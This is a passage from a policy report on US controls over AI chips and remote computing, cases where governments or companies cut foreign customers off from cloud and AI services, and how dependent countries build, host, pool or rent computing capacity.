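The bureau argues that advanced models can support military and intelligence work, including on weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and that customers can train such models on rented chips as well as imported ones. The chairman of the congressional Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party makes the same case more bluntly in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), saying that America's best chips are not for sale to its "foremost enemy".

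A ban on importing chips loses a good part of its effect if China can still rent computing abroad. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of that rental demand goes to South-East Asia. China can't easily replace this rented computing with domestic chips, since the Huawei and Cambricon models she compares perform 55 to 75% below an H100 and compete with phone and car chips for production capacity.

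A reasonable argument for letting Chinese customers rent chips abroad is that the chips stay outside China and their operator can switch them off, which isn't possible with chips in Shanghai. By that argument, American policy looks odd, because officials now review H200 exports to China case by case while restricting access to the same chips in Malaysia. But switching off a machine doesn't undo a training run, and the customer can copy a finished model home within minutes. The operator also usually can't tell from outside what the customer is computing. Licensing makes most sense if officials use it to approve harmless rentals, and they haven't yet had time to show whether they will.

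Third countries bear much of the cost. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. Data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, 31% of it from South-East Asian banks. Even ByteDance's data centres in Finland may need licences. Defenders of the licence requirement can reply that it is not a ban, and that American cloud companies, which are short of power and buildings, may take over the space. Garcia Herrero lists this as a development to watch for rather than one she expects. The owners could still lose a lot of money before new tenants arrive.

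American chip companies object that controls reduce their sales. Their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, criticized the AI Diffusion Rule as a worldwide quota system for mainstream products that risked undermining American leadership (SIA, 2025). In the long term, the worry is that buyers will switch to suppliers outside American control, which will use the revenue to improve. The objection is weak in the short term because other buyers are waiting for the same factory capacity and Huawei makes too few chips to supply many foreign customers. This could change within a few years if chip production catches up with demand or Huawei gets better memory.

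The exemption for American companies is harder to defend to the countries affected. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and Microsoft each want 5,000 chips for neighbouring sites to serve Malaysian hospitals. The Malaysian company needs a licence and can't know how long the decision will take or what conditions will come with it. Microsoft's supplier only has to report the shipment. Banks and customers will notice the difference, even if the Malaysian company eventually gets its chips.

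American officials reply that they can supervise Microsoft more easily because they can inspect its records and prosecute its managers at home. That is a real security reason for the exemption, but American companies still gain a commercial advantage. If the exemption causes local operators to lose business to American ones, a larger share of the region's computing will also come under American data-access and sanctions laws. This is perhaps the most important effect for a country that wants local data centres to become less dependent.

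Critics often say that enforcement is weak, and recent events support them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China (Tang reports both remarks). The Commerce Department's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen before. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, which is probably above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling but within its range.

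Controls can work even if some buyers evade them, as China's small share of new computing power suggests. The new rule also shifts much of the checking to exporters and data-centre operators. They must investigate who owns their customers or risk losing future supplies, though shell companies will deceive some of them.

Congress may add firmer powers. The House has passed a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to remote access, so the policy would no longer depend on how the bureau interprets "export". Senators have proposed tracking chips after they are sold and pressing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Even with stricter laws, a president might be unwilling to use them, because China can retaliate with its own controls on rare earths and other minerals. The current trade truce between the two countries ends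 on 10 January 2027. Whether a data-centre owner in Johor receives a licence therefore depends on trade negotiations between the US and China as well as on the regulations.

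## Cases in which access was withdrawn or restricted

Since 2025, governments and companies have cut off foreign customers from computing services several times, under the laws described above or a company's own terms. Most of the known cases concern email, stored data or finished AI models, and only one clearly involves large numbers of AI chips. The cases became public because a customer complained, a journalist investigated or an official made an announcement, so they show how a cut-off can happen but can't be used to estimate how often cut-offs occur.

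| Customer | What it lost | Who acted, and on what basis | Duration | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | Microsoft email account | Disputed; followed US sanctions of February 2025 | No known restoration | Proton Mail, a Swiss service |
| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner | Microsoft email, Teams and stored data | Microsoft, citing EU sanctions | About eight days in July 2025 | Rediff, an Indian email provider |
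| Unit of Israel's defence ministry | Some cloud storage and AI services | Microsoft, under its terms of service | From September 2025, no announced end | Reportedly another American cloud |
| Companies majority-owned from China | Anthropic's Claude models | Anthropic, under its terms of service | From September 2025, no end date | Other models, including open-weight ones |
| Megaspeed and six related companies | New American chips, and hosting in Malaysia | US Commerce Department and Malaysian government | From November 2026, no end date | Unclear |

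### Sanctions on a court and a refinery

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In November 2024, its judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an order imposing sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Anyone who gives Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risks a fine or prison.

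Three months later, Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, that Khan had lost his email account. Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled it and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail. British banks had also blocked his accounts, although the sanctions were American.

Microsoft gives a different version of events. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated this to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The two versions conflict less than they appear to, because Microsoft denies cutting off the court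 but doesn't deny that Khan lost his account.

The company later made a stronger claim and then retreated from it. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) lists Microsoft's Hugh Milward as a witness at a British parliamentary hearing on 10 February. Milward said the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end the service, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft then apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy, asked it to correct the record and returned to the wording of its 2025 statement. It is still unclear who disconnected the account, but the sanctions were almost certainly the reason, since even Microsoft's version of events starts in the month of Trump's order.

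The International Criminal Court bought much more than email from American companies. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the website Justice Info, reports that the prosecutor's office moved its evidence to RelativityOne, a cloud service from Chicago, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. The office also stores evidence with a Boston company and uses AI to sort material sent in by witnesses and governments. Microsoft helped build some of these systems. Herman von Hebel, who became the court's registrar in 2013, recalls that nobody discussed suppliers' nationality then. The member states refused to increase the budget, and the court wanted to replace piles of paper as efficiently as it could.

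The court therefore had good reason to fear sanctions on the whole institution, which would forbid American companies to serve it, and it prepared for them for more than a year. Staff made backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to leave. In October 2025 the court announced that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source office suite from a company that the German interior ministry founded. By September 2026 it had made the switch and had paid staff months in advance in case its payroll failed, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenDesk covers everyday office work but cannot replace a system that searches and analyses evidence, so the court has probably dealt with the easier part of its dependence first.

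The United States sanctioned the entire court on 9 October 2026, but the Treasury issued four licences the same day that allow some transactions to continue. One permits the activities the court needs to keep operating for 180 days, according to Xinhua, which would take it to early April 2027. Although American officials could have cut off the court's software that day, they chose to allow it under another licence, which covers telecommunications and enterprise software, according to the Treasury notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026).

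*US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) calls the arrangement a six-month ultimatum. The State Department says the 180 days give the court's member states time to show progress on American concerns about its jurisdiction. The court rejects the sanctions and says it will continue its work. But it had already lost money, staff time and suppliers because of the threat before the United States carried any of it out.

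Suppliers outside the United States can also withdraw their services. The Dutch company ProcoliX, which provides cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions, according to *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication CNews. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent what lawyers call overcompliance, when a company does more than sanctions require. If the article is right, a local provider isn't necessarily safer than Microsoft, because a small company with American customers, banks or software may be less willing to take a legal risk than a large one with hundreds of lawyers.

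In April 2025, Smith pledged that Microsoft would "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary, Fortune reported. The pledge seems to be about orders to stop operating in general. It is less clear that it would help a single customer whom Microsoft can no longer legally serve, such as Khan.

The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, including Outlook and Teams. Nayara runs about 8% of India's refining capacity and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. It complained that it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Staff moved their email to Rediff. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services around 30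 July. Microsoft gave little public explanation beyond saying that it was in talks with Nayara about keeping the services running.

Microsoft, an American company, stopped serving an Indian company because of EU sanctions. Microsoft does so much business in Europe that it can't easily ignore EU sanctions, even where they may not strictly apply. A country that rents computing from an American provider therefore has to consider other governments besides the American one. India had some leverage because Microsoft has a large business there and an Indian court could give it orders. Microsoft reversed its decision before the court ruled, so the lawsuit and the negotiations may each have contributed. A smaller country might have had less success.

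The loss of stored data would matter most to a customer that was training a model. A customer that loses a rented cluster mid-run can continue elsewhere only from a checkpoint stored outside the provider's reach. For the Nigerian health ministry's 8-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint takes up roughly 110 gigabytes, which the ministry could copy home in about 15 minutes at one gigabit a second. If it made a copy every few hours, a cut-off would destroy only a few hours' work. For a two-trillion-parameter model, each copy would take about two and a half days at that speed, and the developer would still have to find another large cluster. Finding the cluster would be much harder than copying the data, because frontier-scale computing has no equivalent of a backup email provider.

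### Companies that enforced their own terms

In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft started a review within ten days. On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, held by a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft acted without a government order, relying on its standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

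Microsoft says it did not look at the unit's data because its privacy commitments don't allow that in such an investigation. It instead examined its own records, such as accounts and emails, and found that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get. Providers may therefore not know what their largest customers are doing until an outsider tells them, and may then act on incomplete evidence.

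The suspension was limited, as Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The unit also had several weeks' warning. According to The Guardian, it had stored up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands, moved the data out of the country within days of the first article, and planned to use Amazon's cloud next. Moving that much data in a week takes a connection of more than 100 gigabits a second. At one gigabit a second, it would take two years. Most customers with that much data could not leave as quickly as a well-equipped military.

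Israel has one of the world's most capable technology industries, but its military depended on an American company for a sensitive intelligence system, on machines in a third country. It apparently found a substitute, which another American company was to provide. A customer can escape one company's terms of service by changing provider, but switching between American companies doesn't protect it from restrictions by the American government, which has authority over both companies.

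In September 2025, Anthropic banned organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where it doesn't offer its products. It already refused to offer its Claude models in China, but Chinese groups had been able to use them through subsidiaries elsewhere. The ban applies wherever the subsidiary operates, so a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent lost access.

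Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would use Claude for military purposes or train competing models on its answers. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Some affected customers may have switched to other American models, and others could run open-weight models such as Kimi K2 or DeepSeek-V3 on their own chips. These were reasonable substitutes for many tasks, but probably worse at programming, one of Claude's main uses.

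This ban came more than a year before the American chip rule of November 2026 and uses a similar test, since both are based on a customer's parent company instead of its address. It also shows that a country with plenty of computing power for running models could still lose the model it relies on. The country couldn't download Claude as a precaution, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters.

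### The first weeks of the new chip rule

Malaysia has had more to do than any other country since the American rule on advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. On 18 November, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply and that he would ask the United States to explain how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), he had not yet received evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centres had illegally re-exported chips.

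On 24 November, the United States added the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would help divert advanced hardware. Megaspeed denies the allegations. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia then told data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Accounts differ on whether this was an order or advice.

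If the data centres comply, the Malaysian government will have done something American officials couldn't easily do themselves. The Entity List stops new chips, but chips already in a building in Johor can keep running as long as someone provides space and power.

This case comes closest to a large-scale loss of AI computing. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of the seven companies, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba. Nvidia had earlier found hardware equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites in several countries. If even a tenth of it becomes unavailable to Alibaba or other customers, they will lose enough computing for a substantial training run, though they may have been using it to run finished models.

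On 1 December, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. Johari told parliament that his officials couldn't enforce the American rules without knowing who the importers were. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), he said he had proposed, "Give us a list." CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia lacks proper records of chip customers.

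Malaysia has to ask the United States who owns the machines on its territory, because its own controls don't record who buys chips and keeps them in the country. Those controls, which Malaysia introduced in 2025 under American pressure, require a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country. The United States will soon have better records of new deliveries than Malaysia does, because exporters now have to apply for licences or report their shipments. Chips that arrived earlier will be harder to trace, particularly those that Nvidia sold through server makers and distributors.

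A list of importers would help officials check whether a data centre still has the chips it bought, but it would do less to stop smugglers who only move chips through Malaysia. In October 2026, customs officers at Malaysia's main airport seized 30 servers with AI chips, worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers had come from another Asian country and were bound for a third, with papers describing them as electric components. No Malaysian data centre had ordered them, so the list wouldn't have covered them. Officers had seized 72 servers in June and link both shipments to the same syndicate. At eight chips per server, the two seizures come to about 800 chips, a tiny fraction of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

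Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on the same day that his government would enforce export laws to protect Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit ($57 billion), but that he would not accept conditions that stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. China and Singapore each accounted for about 38 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 60 billion from the United States.

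The economic effects are still mostly predictions. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in those nine months, but these approvals came before the rule. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects with mainly Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, who didn't give his name, said that up to half of the capacity that operators had signed for in South-East Asia might never materialise. His estimate is higher than Garcia Herrero's figure of 32% for the share of live capacity with Chinese owners or tenants.

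Even if he is right, much of that capacity might never have been built. Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects have a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts. Based on Epoch AI's costs, the land, buildings, power and cooling for them would cost about $200 billion to $235 billion, excluding servers, but Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. The former manager explained that operators lock in a price by reserving more electricity than they need, and accept that they may pay a penalty for what they don't use. A fall in reserved capacity would therefore overstate the loss of actual data centres.

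In Thailand, the expected costs come from licences, delays and checks on customers. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) relies on one unnamed source in the local technology industry, who gives no amounts. Operators will have to find out who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the machines and whether the customer rents them on to others. They will need new software and staff who know foreign regulations. Ordinary hosting and corporate cloud services without advanced AI chips should continue as before.

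Unrented machines could cost operators more than the paperwork. Most of a data centre's costs are fixed once it has bought its chips, so an operator that loses a quarter of its rental business has to charge the remaining customers a third more to earn the same revenue. It can't easily do that if Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer the same chips nearby. The Thai source expects these three companies to face the least disruption and to win customers who want reliable access to new hardware. Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may turn to Chinese chips instead, though Huawei has few to spare.

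No existing rental to a Chinese customer has to stop before 17 February 2027, when the period for obtaining a licence ends. Until then, operators and banks have to decide on new projects without knowing how many licences the United States will grant, and some will probably wait.

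## What dependent countries have tried, and forecasts of their share

Governments that worry about losing access to foreign computing can build their own, host foreign companies on negotiated terms, pool resources with allies, or keep renting with better safeguards. Many combine these approaches. India, for example, subsidises the use of chips at Indian companies and offers foreign data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts 184 "sovereign AI" projects worldwide, 59% of them for infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers.

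Announced sites take years to open and some never do, so it helps to compare the programmes with an existing site. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in December 2025 and drew a little over 200 megawatts. That is about 230,000 H100-equivalents, each drawing roughly 0.9 kilowatts.

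| Programme | Announced | Money | Built or in use | Size relative to Abilene in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | 19 sites | EU and national budgets | Several supercomputers, of which JUPITER is the largest | 0.1 (JUPITER alone) |
| EU gigafactories | Up to seven sites, 600,000 H100-equivalents | About €1 billion of €30 billion firm in July 2026 | None | 2.6 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 10,000 chips at first | About $1.25 billion over five years | About 38,000 chips on offer by late 2025 | Up to about 0.2 |
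| Cassava, five African countries | 12,000 chips | Mostly private | First stage planned for South Africa | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Abu Dhabi campus, first phase | 1.4 of 5 gigawatts | State-linked and private investors | Under construction | 6 to 7 |

The Indian figure is calculated as if every chip were an H100, although some are weaker. Cassava's figure is a range because it could buy either H100s or B200s.

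### Building at home

A country with its own chips can decide whose work runs first, and no foreign company can suspend its account. It may also make money. *Tomorrow's market today*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that a megawatt-hour of electricity, which cost about $95 on European wholesale markets in 2025, could earn the owner of the newest AI chips around $8,540 at Amazon's list prices. Much of that revenue has to pay for the chips, and the estimate is optimistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume lower prices and chips that sit idle 30% of the time, so they expect a 100-megawatt Blackwell site to earn nearly $200 million a month at first, or about $2,700 per megawatt-hour.

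The EU's 19 AI factories combine public supercomputers with free support for start-ups and small companies. Its planned gigafactories would be much larger and mostly private. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU and its member states will buy computing time at up to seven of them, as "anchor" customers whose orders should attract more than €20 billion of private investment. Eighteen countries have signed up to buy jointly, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria are not among them.

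E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* lists four smaller sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three larger ones with 40,000 to 100,000 each. The lower numbers are minimums for the first stage, in H100-equivalents. At those minimums, the seven sites would open with a total of 220,000, slightly less computing power than Abilene had in December 2025. If the higher numbers are also H100-equivalents, the finished sites would have 600,000, equal to 2.7% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and a much smaller share by the time they are complete.

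One large gigafactory would still be useful for training. With 40,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, it could do 10^26 FLOP in about 73 days. With 100,000, it could match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in about nine months, but only if nobody else used the site. The EU wants it to serve researchers, public bodies and companies.

Only about €1 billion of this money was firm when bidding opened, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. Public funding could reach €10 billion, with up to €1 billion for each smaller site and €2 billion for each larger one. Most of it would come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The Commission expects each site to need at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so private investors would have to pay well over half.

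Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. Three weeks before that, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that the deadline was now 3 December. The lack of bids at that point is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one consortium of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton.

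Governments caused the next delay. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states can finish their budget procedures. The deadline for the larger sites is still in December. Winners have up to 18 months to open their sites, which means the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and up to another year to expand them. The Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in gigafactories in June 2025. Abilene received its first chips that same month and had 100,000 six months later.

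The gigafactories would change who operates the machines more than who supplies them. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. The United States could therefore block the supply of chips for expansions and replacements, though chips already installed would keep running. Nvidia's chips also depend on Nvidia's software.

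Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) also questions the plan. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", with public money guaranteeing part of the demand. A private owner has to find customers for the rest of the capacity, and those with the most money are American AI companies. The EU can reserve the computing time it pays for, but it may have little say over who uses the rest.

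Europe controls its own power grids, but they are a bottleneck. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits for a grid connection of up to ten years in the Netherlands and seven in Germany, compared with one to three years in most of the United States. Some governments are trying to shorten these waits. France has identified sites that already have land permits, including four near power stations where a connection could be almost immediate.

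India has moved faster by subsidising the rental of privately owned chips instead of building a central cluster. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, the government pays part of the rent for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 companies were offering 38,000 chips, nearly four times the programme's original target. That would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three months if the chips were all in one place, but they are spread over many providers and some may be idle.

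The mission has had a clearer success with Bhashini, the government's existing translation service for Indian languages. Bhashini has moved from foreign clouds to infrastructure in India, so the United States can no longer shut it down by giving an order to a cloud company. Translation suits this kind of move because it needs only inference. India still needs foreign suppliers to replace the chips that run Bhashini when they wear out.

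Cassava Technologies, a pan-African telecoms and data-centre company, plans to install 12,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, an average of 2,400 per country, drawing about 3 megawatts. A single cluster of 2,400 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in 40 days, so the plan would make a large difference on a continent where only South Africa had AI chips in the big public clouds in 2025. The Nigerian health ministry would also no longer have to send its patient notes to Ireland. But the project is still mainly a plan, and it depends on a single American chip supplier and on grids that fail often.

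### Hosting foreign companies on negotiated terms

A country that hosts foreign data centres gets the buildings, the tax revenue and some influence without finding all the money or customers itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can require the operator to work with local partners, keep data in the country and share knowledge. They also think a government can negotiate more easily with a company that has already spent billions on a site than with one that serves the country from abroad.

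The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. The Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, part of which OpenAI and Oracle will operate under the name Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the first 1.4 gigawatts will be complete by January 2028. At Abilene's power per chip, this first part would hold at least 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as all seven European gigafactories combined at full size. Saudi Arabia has announced three projects of 1 to 1.5 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

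American licences determine how much of this the Gulf states can fill with chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi state-owned company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Each company's allowance equals about 80,000 H100s, enough to fill roughly 70 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Gigawatt-scale campuses will need many times more chips, so the United States can attach new conditions as they grow.

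A host country's strongest source of leverage is its electricity supply. Officials in the UAE can direct state-owned utilities to serve data centres first, and a government that controls the power supply can also cut it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the influence of oil exporters and think that even a single-digit share of the world's computing could give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. The comparison seems to overstate the leverage over training, since a run spread over several sites can continue without one of them. The threat is more serious for inference, because customers notice an outage immediately.

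Hosting doesn't give the country control over the models. OpenAI decides which ones run in Abu Dhabi and when to update them, and a local copy soon becomes outdated without updates. Hosting also carries considerable physical risk. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, and it has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. By one estimate, war insurance in the Gulf cost $5 million per $100 million of coverage after the fighting began, 19 times the earlier price.

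Poorer host countries may also give away too much in tax breaks. India's tax holiday could save the operator of a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider this an expensive way to attract an industry that is already profitable, and would prefer that governments approve projects faster.

### Pooling with allies

Their own proposal is a "compute coalition", a loose network of democracies, led by the United States, that would build data centres in one another's territory and cooperate on the supply chain. They argue that no single democracy has enough power, capital, minerals and factories, but that together these countries do. The Netherlands and Japan make the best chip-making equipment, Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, and Canada and northern Europe have clean electricity.

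The economic part of the argument rests on a model of one 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. A site of that size holds about as much computing as a fully expanded large gigafactory. The model estimates the revenue, running costs, investment and taxes for each year and adds up what they are worth today:

value = Σ (cash flow in year t ÷ 1.06^t) + discounted resale value

The 1.06 reflects a 6% annual cost of capital after inflation, and the sum covers 12 years of operation. Chips rent for $10 an hour at first, and the price falls as newer ones appear. The owner replaces the chips every four years. An American site comes to about $10 billion.

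| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity twice as expensive | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that speed matters most. They estimate that getting from project approval to first operation takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

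The cost of delay comes almost entirely from the assumed cost of capital. At 6%, receiving $10 billion one year later reduces its present value by 10 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06), or $0.57 billion, very close to the model's result. A developer racing to release the best AI model probably loses much more, though an owner who rents out ordinary cloud capacity may not. The model also assumes the same revenue everywhere. A 5% increase in revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, which is more than the UAE's 3.5% lead over the United States. In a prolonged war, the UAE would fall to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

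The country rankings are therefore fragile, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues largely acknowledge. They have moderate to low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and the Indian grid estimate relies mainly on two projects by one company. Their broader finding that cheap land or labour can't make much difference is more convincing, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of the investment and cost about the same everywhere.

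For each country, they recommend fast approval for projects that bring clean power or pay for grid upgrades, and fees to discourage speculative connection requests. Industry insiders told them that two-thirds of such requests disappear when developers have to pay. They also favour letting new power plants connect before all grid upgrades are finished, as Texas does, and asking data centres to use less power at peak times. According to the International Energy Agency, the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centres if the centres cut their grid use 1% of the time.

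They want countries to create joint fast tracks for investment screening, adopt common safety and transparency rules, and invest together in critical minerals. More ambitiously, coalition members could get preferential access to chips under a system like the AI Diffusion Rule, but negotiated with allies instead of imposed on them. Phillips-Robins advised the US Commerce Secretary from 2023 to 2025, when the department wrote that rule.

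Such an agreement would make access more predictable without making members independent. They would still rely on American chips and mostly on American companies, and a later president could withdraw, as the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule within months. Members would have the most leverage where the United States depends on them. For example, a Dutch threat to withhold chip-making equipment would be more serious than a threat to switch off a data centre near Amsterdam, though withholding it would also hurt the Netherlands.

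*Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that "N-2" states, its term for those other than the United States and China, pool their resources. Each would specialise in what it does well, and together they would own enough computing to make their dependence reversible. The paper cites EuroHPC as a precedent, with some justification, since European countries have bought and shared supercomputers through it for years. But sharing time on a machine for climate research is easier than agreeing on who may use scarce AI chips in a crisis. Neither version of pooling has yet produced a large shared AI cluster.

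### Renting with safeguards

Renting is the cheapest approach for a country that needs computing power only occasionally. The country pays only for the hours it uses, can move to newer chips as they arrive, and doesn't risk being left with an empty data centre. The World Bank points out that computing is easy to trade across borders and advises governments to weigh the costs and benefits of domestic data centres case by case.

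A rough break-even point shows when this makes sense:

break-even use = yearly cost of owning a chip ÷ (hourly rent × 8,760 hours)

An H100 with its share of the data centre costs about $46,000 at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, or roughly $10,000 a year over five years including electricity. Owning is cheaper than renting at Amazon's list price of about $12 an hour for anyone who uses the chip more than 10% of the time. At $3 an hour, which a large customer might negotiate, the threshold is 38%. Staff and spare capacity would raise both thresholds. A university that trains a few models a year should probably rent, while a national translation service that runs day and night has a good financial case for owning.

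"Sovereign cloud" contracts are meant to reduce foreign control while keeping the convenience of renting. They differ mainly in who runs the machines. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own European companies and staff. In France, S3NS, a company controlled by the defence group Thales, runs a cloud based on Google's software. Other customers choose a European provider and open-source software, as the International Criminal Court did for its office work.

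Amazon's version protects customers from ordinary mistakes and makes it harder for staff abroad to see their data. It is less certain to protect them from an American order, because the parent company is still American. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. S3NS puts a French company between the customer and Google, so a cut-off would probably stop updates before it stopped the service. Even a wholly European provider usually runs on American chips and may drop a customer for fear of sanctions, as a Dutch supplier of the International Criminal Court reportedly did.

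American policy advisers also see cloud services as a source of lasting influence. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends that the US government promote American-run clouds over sales of hardware alone, partly because clouds create more "stickiness", which also makes it harder for customers to leave. The recommendation applies mainly to countries that are not close allies.

A contract with a second supplier reduces that cost only if the customer can switch to it. To switch, the customer needs recent copies of its data and models outside the first provider's reach, software that runs on both clouds, and a right to enough chips from the second supplier. If both suppliers are American, the customer is still exposed to American sanctions.

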